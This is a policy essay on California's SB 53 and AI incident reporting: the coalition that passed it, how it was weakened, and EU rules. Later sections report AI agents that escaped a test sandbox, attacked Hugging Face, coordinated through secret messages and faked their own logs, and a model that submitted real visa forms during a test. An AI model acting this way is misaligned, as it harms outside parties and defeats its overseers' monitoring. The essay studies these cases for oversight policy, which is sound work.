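Loss of control poses a related problem, because the warning may come too late. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) considers a scenario in which AI progress is extremely rapid and models commonly hide goals their developers would reject. In that case, waiting for clear evidence of danger might not leave enough time to solve the technical problems and prepare governments to respond.

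ARI makes the objection about SB 53. The act does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even one it finds in a model it has already released, and provides no mechanism for an emergency response. A company's own framework may oblige it to reduce the risk, but ARI notes that the company can abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy.

Advocates of disclosure can reply that warning signs often appear well before a fast disaster. Before a model carries out a devastating cyberattack, its developer may see its scores rise on hacking tests, or catch it evading controls during internal use. Charnock and colleagues think that test results and information about how independently a model works could reveal such changes to outsiders. A report at that stage could leave months for a response. This is a good reason to want more detail about internal models than SB 53's brief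 summaries provide.

They can also argue that stronger powers would not work without disclosure. Kwon and Casper examined a proposed federal law that would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Officials would first have to know which developers to ask, and they might not know about a system that a company used only internally. A power to shut down dangerous models would be similarly hard to use on a model that officials had never heard of.

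After the veto of SB 1047, the realistic choice in 2025 may have been between SB 53 and no state law on catastrophic AI risk. ARI called SB 53 a good first step but opposed it as a model for a federal law. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also praises the act in the hope that later legislation will build on it.

These replies make a convincing case for starting with disclosure but a much weaker one for stopping there, and few of the advocates discussed here suggest stopping. If a model's abilities jump suddenly, or if it conceals them from its own developer, the developer may have nothing useful to report. The Legislature conceded in its findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. For a harm that unfolds within hours, most of the protection has to come from care the developer took beforehand, and SB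 53 largely lets the developer decide how much care to take.

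## Why the two groups agreed

SB 53 lets large developers decide how much care to take, and it gives people injured by a model no new right to sue. People focused on outcomes and people focused on accountability both had reasons to want a stronger law, yet many of them backed this one. They may have agreed on the rule while disagreeing about its purpose, or settled for what was left after stronger proposals failed. The leading AI companies may also have let through a law that placed little burden on them and might cause problems for their competitors. More than one of these explanations could be true. Participation in the agreement was also narrower than it looks.

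### Who supported SB 53 and who stayed out

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organizations that propose it or help its author promote it. SB 53 had three sponsors. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic inequality, and Secure AI Project works on AI safety. Encode, a youth-led group, began in 2020 by opposing the use of algorithms in California's bail system and later took up catastrophic risk as well. Both concerns were therefore present among the sponsors, and Encode had worked on both.

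The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 56 supporters in September 2025, although three of the entries are different names for Encode. The table sorts some of the supporters by their main work.

| Type of organization | Examples in support | Opposed, or opposed unless amended |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Policy, Redwood Research | None |
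| Labor and economic justice | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, TechEquity Action | None |
| Children, parents and young people | Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Young People's Alliance | None |
| Privacy and oversight of technology companies | Oakland Privacy, Center for Digital Democracy, Tech Oversight California | None |
| Frontier AI developers | Anthropic | None |
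| Trade associations | None | California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, TechNet and six others |

More than a dozen of the supporters are safety groups. The best-known civil-rights organizations, the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, don't appear on either side. Neither does any association of trial lawyers, though its members would have had an obvious interest in a law on company liability. These groups may simply have been busy with other bills. Most of the support from groups concerned with accountability came from unions, privacy groups and child advocates, so "lawyers and safety advocates" describes the arguments for the bill better than the coalition behind it.

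The lists were also out of date. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) gives supporters as of 9 September but omits Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill the day before. Both sides were partly arguing about earlier drafts. In a letter reprinted in the committee's document, Secure AI Project and its allies praise the bill for sending incident reports to the Attorney General, although the current text sent them to Cal OES. In its opposing letter, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, criticizes a 100-million-dollar threshold for computing costs that the September bill did not contain.

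In July, when the bill was about to gain a requirement for independent audits, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 40 supporters. All 40 were still on the September list, after the requirement had been removed, along with 16 new ones. Some may not have noticed the change, but none had publicly withdrawn their support over it.

The Legislature backed SB 53's main transparency provisions by a comfortable majority, but not unanimously. The Senate's vote of 37 to none in May came before Wiener announced those provisions in July, when Encode AI (2025) welcomed them as a "trust-but-verify" approach. The final text passed by 57 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

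### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this sort of alliance in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He wrote mainly about judges, who often have to decide a case together without sharing a theory of justice. They can agree on the result, or on a modest principle that supports it, without settling the deeper question. In ordinary politics too, people may agree to protect an endangered species although one thinks humans owe something to other species, another worries about the ecosystem and a third hopes for new medicines. Sunstein thought such agreements were often good because they let people with lasting disagreements act together and treat each other with respect.

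A published safety framework can serve both groups for different reasons. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that transparency requirements were "evidence-generating policy", which would help legislators target later rules. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, noted that a judge or jury in a lawsuit could also consult published policies to decide what counts as reasonable care. A framework can therefore help a plaintiff even if the safety advocates who backed it don't care about tort law and the plaintiff's lawyer doesn't believe in loss of control.

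In their letter, the bill's supporters almost entirely avoided the question of its purpose. They quoted four recommendations from Newsom's working group and matched each to a provision of the bill. This was a sensible way to persuade a governor who had commissioned the recommendations. It also meant that the coalition of safety and technology-equity groups did not have to say which harms mattered most, or whether they wanted to prevent those harms or hold someone responsible for them.

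But Sunstein's idea explains how the groups could agree on disclosure, not why they stopped there. Safety advocates could also have backed audits because an auditor might find a dangerous model before release, and lawyers because an audit would produce evidence of a broken promise. In July, many of them were supporting a bill that later included audits. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the Assembly committee added them despite renewed objections from the industry. The final law has no audit requirement, so it leaves out something the groups had in common.

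### What survived from SB 1047

The most direct evidence about why the law took this shape comes from SB 1047, a failed bill that would have regulated how companies built and released their most powerful models. Wiener softened it in August 2024 by removing a perjury penalty and changing the legal standard for developers (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition anyway, and Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

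The table, based on the two Assembly analyses, compares SB 1047 with SB 53 as amended in July and as signed by Newsom.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 after the July amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developer publishes its reasons for releasing a model | Developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments |
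| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer discloses whether it can | No specific duty |
| Independent audits | Required | Required every year from 2030 | None |
| Official oversight | New Board of Frontier Models issues guidance and rules | Attorney General can redefine which developers the law covers | Department of Technology advises the Legislature |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Must check whether customers intend to train a covered model | No duty | No duty |
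| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offenses | 10 million dollars | 1 million dollars |

Almost all the proposed rules for developers' conduct were dropped between 2024 and July 2025. Between July and September, the bill also lost most of the ways to check what developers said about themselves.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto explain little of this. His first complaint was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and limits most of its duties to companies with high revenues, so the same complaint applies to it. He also objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 doesn't make that distinction either. His call for rules based on evidence does point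 toward disclosure, but in the same message he wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe consequences.

The experts he appointed did not recommend the cuts either. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* called it surprising that the group's draft report so closely echoed the principles of the vetoed bill, especially since Li, one of the group's three leaders, had lobbied against that bill. The final report favored outside evaluation of models, but the Legislature still removed the audits.

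The September analysis gives a plainer reason for narrowing the bill: "to address opposition concerns". According to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025), Wiener was negotiating in late August with technology companies that opposed the bill and trying to win over Newsom. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills go forward. It came out of the committee weaker on 29 August, and Wiener weakened it again on 5 September with dozens of changes.

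Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, whose members include large AI companies. When the newspaper asked who had requested particular edits, a spokesperson said the office was "unable to answer these questions".

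It is still possible to compare the changes with what the opponents had asked for. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce sent the committee a long list of objections. By September:

- the Attorney General had lost the power to redefine which developers the law covered;
- the separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" had gone, and harm had to come from a single incident rather than a "scheme, or course of conduct";
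- the law excluded risks from information that was already public;
- companies could use their existing model documentation as the new transparency report;
- statements made reasonably and in good faith no longer counted as false or misleading;
- contractors had lost their whistleblower protection.

The coalition had requested all of these changes or something close to them. It also wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and a law that depended on a model's riskiness rather than its developer's size, but it got neither. So many matches between requests and amendments are unlikely to be a coincidence, although a match doesn't prove that the request caused the amendment, particularly when several parties may have wanted the same thing.

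Some of the cuts weakened or removed provisions central to what safety groups wanted. The July text required a company to report any theft of its model weights and the first time a model crossed one of the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The final act covers theft only if it leads to death or injury, and it doesn't require a report when a model crosses a threshold. Woodside explained that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute said that theft of the weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. Both of their organizations were on the September list of supporters.

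Supporters who wanted accountability also lost provisions. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted versions of a company's safety documents, but SB 53 does not include that power. The Chamber of Commerce coalition had argued that it would be better not to require sensitive disclosures than to make companies justify their redactions.

The sponsors' history also suggests that they settled for disclosure. Economic Security California Action and Encode had both sponsored SB 1047 the year before. They had wanted safety duties and penalties for harm, but they came back with a bill that made companies describe their safety practices. They would probably have accepted the stronger duties if Newsom had been willing to sign them, though they may well have come to value disclosure more after reading the working group's report.

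### What the companies stood to gain

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle argued that lasting regulations often have two kinds of supporter. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists publicly supported it on moral grounds. Bootleggers benefited because it closed their legal competitors one day a week, and they could keep quiet while the Baptists argued for it. In the case of SB 53, the advocacy groups would be the Baptists and some of the AI companies would be the bootleggers.

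Anthropic supported SB 53 publicly. In its letter to the Legislature, the company said that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and would create a "level playing field". It also contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. In July, the Assembly committee had adopted a revenue threshold of 100 million dollars and noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for a transparency law. So the company had some influence on the bill and expected to comply with it easily.

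Some competitors were further from meeting a reporting requirement. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro months before publishing its safety report, and that OpenAI had decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1. A law requiring a report at release would remove whatever time these companies gained by delaying or skipping it. The July letter from the Chamber of Commerce coalition mentioned "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned the Legislature against granting competitive advantages, which suggests that companies had also noticed the effect on competition.

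The cost to rivals is easy to exaggerate, though. Google and OpenAI already knew how to write safety reports and could easily afford to. SB 53 also exempts small developers from most of its duties, whereas a law meant to protect established companies would normally burden small ones most. The trade associations complained about this exemption.

Most of the industry did not behave as though it wanted the law:

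- OpenAI wrote to Newsom without mentioning SB 53 by name and argued that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with California's rules, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*.
- Google took no public position.
- Meta launched a super PAC, a political fund that can spend without limit on elections, to resist AI regulation.
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, claimed that many state AI bills risked violating constitutional limits on the regulation of interstate commerce.
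- The Chamber of Progress said that detailed transparency reports would weaken companies' "competitive edge" and could help attackers find weaknesses in their models.

Google's silence fits Yandle's story, since his bootleggers could also stay silent. The other four positions are harder to reconcile with it. OpenAI's request is perhaps the easiest to explain by cost, because the company had already signed the EU code and would have liked to do the work only once. The final act partly meets that request by letting Cal OES accept federal rules that are at least as strict as California's.

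Anthropic's motives were probably mixed too. In August 2024, it told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. That bill would have required much more of the company than SB 53 does, so Anthropic's support for state regulation can't have depended entirely on compliance being easy.

Low cost helps explain why the fight over SB 53 was so much smaller. SB 1047 had 165 opponents. The Assembly committee listed nine for SB 53, and four of those would have dropped their opposition if the Legislature had amended the bill as they wanted. No frontier developer was among the nine. KQED headlined its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The low cost mattered even where companies did not support the bill, because most of them no longer thought it worth campaigning for another veto.

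### The drafting of the EU code

The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft its code of practice, and three of their four working groups dealt with safety. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment, and Bengio chaired the one on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had long argued for democratic control of technology companies, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. The Commission gave leading roles to people from both traditions that met in California.

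Some of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Bommasani was a vice-chair of the code's transparency group while helping to write the California Report. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for responsible reporting, was a vice-chair under Schaake. The similarity between the two sets of rules is therefore only weak evidence that people reached the same conclusion independently.

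The European agreement came under strain over which risks to include. The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to cover harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks companies would have to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology's European office objected, and Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act also protested to the Commission.

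The final code restored part of what the third draft had removed by requiring companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify the systemic risks their models pose. But it names only four risks that companies must always assess in full: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

California's law also leaves out discrimination, but privacy and child-protection groups supported it. The difference may be that European groups were defending something the AI Act had already given them, whereas California's groups gave up nothing by supporting a separate law on catastrophic risk. They could pursue bias and child safety in other bills. This is good evidence for Sunstein's account but also shows its limits, since people with different reasons can support the same rule only until they have to choose which of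 those reasons it will serve.

We can infer less about the companies' values from whether they signed the code, because the AI Act bound them in any case. Google and OpenAI signed, though neither endorsed SB 53. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

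Meta's refusal counts against the theory that companies accept disclosure because they already publish safety plans. Meta had published its own frontier AI framework in February 2025, five months before it turned down the code. Having a plan evidently doesn't make a company willing to let a regulator judge it, though signing the code would also have committed Meta to things that its framework did not contain.

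### Evidence that would separate the explanations

On the public record, political bargaining explains the content of SB 53 better than the other two accounts do, because it explains which provisions were dropped and when. Agreement without shared reasons explains why the coalition held together as those provisions were dropped. The companies' interests explain Anthropic's support and the weakness of the opposition reasonably well, but not why groups with no commercial stake backed the law.

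The drafting records from August and September 2025 would be the best test. If safety groups had asked for the narrower definitions because they thought vague duties were unworkable, the deletions would look less like concessions. If Anthropic had asked for the audits to be removed, its support would look more self-interested. Wiener's office has not published anything that settles either question.

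The companies' behavior after the law took effect in January 2026 is also relevant. If the law required almost no extra work, their safety documents should look much the same as before. If it mainly burdened the less careful companies, Google and OpenAI should have started publishing safety reports more promptly, while Anthropic changed little. Researchers could check this by comparing the dates of model releases and safety reports in 2025 and 2026, although the year's incidents might have made companies more careful even without the law.

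A company's support for a proposed duty reveals more when the company does not already fulfill it. Anthropic's response to a proposal requiring audits by someone it didn't choose would be a fair test. OpenAI's 2026 request for a stronger law is harder to interpret because it came after the attacks over which California is now suing the company.

What the advocates ask for once they no longer have to compromise can help show why they agreed on disclosure. If bargaining produced the agreement, both groups should now be pressing for the provisions they lost. If they also had different reasons for supporting disclosure, they should start to disagree about priorities, with some wanting a power to shut down dangerous models and others a right for injured people to sue. That disagreement would soon show if a legislator had time for only one of those bills.

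## Whether incident reports reach someone who can act

In July 2026, about six months after SB 53's incident-reporting rule took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The rule's supporters had feared this kind of event, in which AI escapes its developer's control and harms an outsider. People who wanted to prevent another attack and people who wanted to hold OpenAI accountable both had reason to want a report, but a state official later told legislators that the law had not required one.

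### What SB 53 makes companies report

A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models. The text of the act, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws, recognizes four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
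2. Harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

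Stolen weights and loss of control count as reportable incidents only once somebody has died or been hurt. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* reports that late amendments added this condition to both. The catastrophe category also requires harm. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch object that a company has no duty to report a specific risk until harm has occurred. They are right except about deception of the developer, which a company may have to report before anyone outside has been harmed.

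The company must report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. A company that loses control of a model and expects deaths within days, but has seen no injuries yet, may not have to report to the state unless the model also deceived it.

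The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can file reports through the same confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but the act lets it choose whether to review those from the public.

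Few people will read an incident report, because the act exempts it from California's public records law. Before sharing one with the Legislature or another part of government, Cal OES must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES will also send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized annual report, which must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

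### Deadlines in Europe and other states

The EU code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm and run from when a company learns that its model was involved. New York's RAISE Act has a single short deadline, which Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced when she signed the law.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
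| SB 53, California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
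| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred |

Illinois also requires incident reports under SB 315. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the Illinois and New York laws as similar to California's.

The jurisdictions also differ in who receives the reports. In the EU, reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A company that has signed the code must send updates at least every four weeks while a serious incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In New York, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. In California, they go to an emergency-management agency that has no power under SB 53 to order a developer to do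 anything.

None of these arrangements automatically makes a company's report public. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential. The New York office and Cal OES will both issue annual reports.

### The attack on Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them score well. They took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

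According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR's investigators found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a message board and left one another secret messages there. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI. In its August technical report, OpenAI says it found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. It chose to tell the public within days, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

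The incident clearly doesn't meet three of SB 53's definitions. No one has reported a death or bodily injury, which rules out the stolen-weights and loss-of-control categories, even though OpenAI plainly did lose control. The catastrophe category does list cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, as the agents' attack was, but no public account suggests damage close to the billion-dollar threshold.

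Deception of the developer is much harder to rule out. An agent that falsifies its own logs looks much like a model using deception to defeat its developer's monitoring. KQED reads the act as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that a test of unrestricted hacking invites a model to evade monitoring. It could also say that the attack didn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. That reply seems weaker, because hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company without human direction.

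At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local didn't report which part of the definition he thought was missing. He spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, including the faked logs, so he may not have known about the best evidence for the deception category. If OpenAI learned of the faked logs only during that investigation, its 15 days would arguably have started then. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this incident could still have been reportable.

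If *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is right about the amendments, an earlier version of the bill would have covered a loss of control that injured nobody, and OpenAI would have had to report the attack by early August.

### How the EU rules would treat the same attack

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI policy research group. Whether the AI Act required this is a matter of inference. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The attack killed nobody, but in July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners, which would bear on whether fundamental rights laws were breached.

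The code strengthens the case that OpenAI had a duty to report, because its five-day deadline is written for serious cybersecurity breaches and mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the code, and it probably had five days from learning of its models' role, or until about 25 July. But the agents ran on a combination of models, including one that OpenAI had not released, and the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the European market. OpenAI may have sent the notification because it thought the rules applied, or it may have done so as a precaution.

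So the same attack probably fell within the European rules and, on Cal OES's reading, outside the Californian ones. But GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation of an incident, which leaves the company to explain its own failure.

In the investigation that OpenAI volunteered, METR and Redwood Research agreed to study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told Mission Local that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when", which anyone trying to hold OpenAI responsible would want to answer first.

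### Choosing what a reporting system is for

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries where accidents can be deadly, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and rail. They identify seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make. The most important is whether the system is meant to help an industry learn from failures or to hold someone responsible for them. They found that few systems do both, because the two purposes tend to require opposite designs. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake will keep quiet, but a regulator who promises never to punish anyone gives up much of its power.

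A reporting system's purpose affects who should receive the reports. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, since they can punish a company that breaks the rules. Agencies without that power are better placed to collect candid reports, and they have less reason to discourage reports that would make a regulator look bad. California's choice falls between the two. Earlier versions of SB 53 sent reports to the Attorney General, who enforces the act. The final version sends them to Cal OES, which does not enforce the act but may pass the reports to other state agencies. The act gives a company no protection if its report reveals a violation, so the company's lawyers will probably draft the report with the Attorney General in mind.

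Wei and Heim favor collecting incident information from many kinds of people. They cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) through at least one channel. Air traffic staff supplied only 7 percent of the reports in the database, but they added information to another 7 percent that also came from other sources. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. SB 53 lets a victim like Hugging Face file a report, but only of a critical safety incident, and a victim can rarely know whether a model deceived its developer.

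Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that independent reporting should also cover smaller models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on ordinary devices could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. This worm adapted its strategy as it spread. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models but doesn't require it, and it requires no reporting from companies that build only smaller models.

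Of the choices in designing a reporting system, what to count as an incident most clearly affects prevention. Safety engineers value reports of near misses because near misses are much more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, SB 53 collects reports on a tiny fraction of the events developers could learn from.

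Some of the near misses of 2026 are now public. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and nobody was hurt, so SB 53 almost certainly didn't apply. Anthropic told the government anyway and disclosed the episode publicly in October. If other developers had heard about it in May, they could have checked whether their own test environments were connected to live websites.

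A wider definition could bring officials more trivial reports than they can handle, but a narrow or vague one can also do harm. For evidence, Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies had used the exemption to avoid reporting thefts in which the hackers also took the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations could create a similar loophole if companies read it as broadly as KQED does, since developers discover much of their models' worst behavior during evaluations.

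### Why pilots report their mistakes

The best-known learning system, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim say it regularly alerts the industry to hazards and has turned up information unavailable from other sources. They trace its success to a few features. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so pilots and other staff have less to fear from it. It removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA can't use them to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The FAA also involved the industry early in the system's design.

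SB 53 resembles this system less than the word "confidential" might suggest.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff | The developer; members of the public may |
| Duty to report | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| What they report | Hazards and near misses | Mostly events that have already caused serious harm |
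| Who receives reports | NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines | Cal OES, which may pass them to other agencies |
| Use in punishment | Barred, with exceptions | No bar |
| What others learn | Regular warnings about hazards | One anonymized report a year |

A count of reports doesn't show how many accidents the system prevented. The factors that Wei and Heim list are explanations offered after the fact, but the railroads help test them. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation model and hired NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought the system was ineffective. A neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough when the industry didn't want to participate.

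Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would want to join a voluntary reporting program like the FAA's. The companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but AI companies have almost no unions. The FAA's close relationship with the airlines could also be a bad model for AI, because a similar one might let AI companies capture their regulator.

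Anonymity would also be hard to preserve. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a report about hundreds of agents attacking another AI company would identify its source. However, a state can more easily compel a handful of companies to take part than the railroad regulator could persuade 800 companies. The state would still have to offer them something in return for candor, and SB 53 relies only on penalties.

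### Prevention without publication

If SB 53 had covered near misses and OpenAI had reported the irregular activity it noticed in May, Cal OES could have warned Anthropic, Google and Meta without naming OpenAI, and asked OpenAI what it was doing about the problem. That might have prevented the July attack. For someone who judges reporting by its outcomes, the confidential report would have been enough, and publishing it might have made OpenAI less willing to report again. Evidence from healthcare offers some support for this worry. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits.

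Someone who cares about accountability would be less satisfied, particularly if the warning had failed. OpenAI would have attacked Hugging Face after knowing for two months that something was wrong, and state officials would have known too. Keeping the report confidential would have protected both OpenAI and Cal OES, because neither Hugging Face nor voters could have asked why the company kept testing or why the agency let it.

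Publication may also help prevent incidents. After OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, other developers looked for similar incidents and, as Matias and Zhang report, quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. A private warning might have had the same effect, but public attention surely made the incident harder to ignore. Mandatory reports to an enforcer may also deter carelessness. According to Wei and Heim, a study by Kesari found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent on average.

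Both groups could therefore support a system with two channels, which is close to Wei and Heim's suggestion that pursuing both goals may take more than one system. Engineers and companies would report near misses in confidence to an agency that can't punish them. When a model harmed an outsider, the company would have to file a report with a regulator, which would publish it once the immediate danger had passed. Each group would concede something and gain something in return, though they would still argue over borderline cases, such as a near miss that revealed gross negligence.

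SB 53 offers a worse trade-off. It keeps incident reports from the public, as a learning system would, but doesn't collect the near misses that make such a system worthwhile. Companies face penalties, as they would under an accountability system, yet injured outsiders can't see the reports. The law still prevents a company from lawfully hiding a true catastrophe from the state, though one that large would be hard to hide anyway.

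The federal government may soon collect incident reports too. In October, according to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Department of War, to work out a reporting process. If that process is at least substantially equivalent to California's rule, Cal OES may let companies follow it instead, and the act doesn't require that the federal reports also go to California. Companies would avoid some duplicate paperwork. In cybersecurity, as Wei and Heim note, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. But California could end up relying on the federal government for information about incidents involving its own companies' models.

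### What Cal OES could reveal in January

It isn't publicly known whether any company has filed a critical safety incident report. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for a report. The records exemption prevents outsiders from reading the reports, though it doesn't obviously prevent Cal OES from saying how many it has received.

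The first annual report, which the act calls for from 1 January 2027, should at least settle that. Random Lengths News counts "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and California's suit against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control. A total of zero would therefore show that the definitions exclude most of what has gone wrong, that companies are failing to report, or both. Cal OES could help readers tell which by explaining how it interprets the deception category and the exclusion for evaluations.

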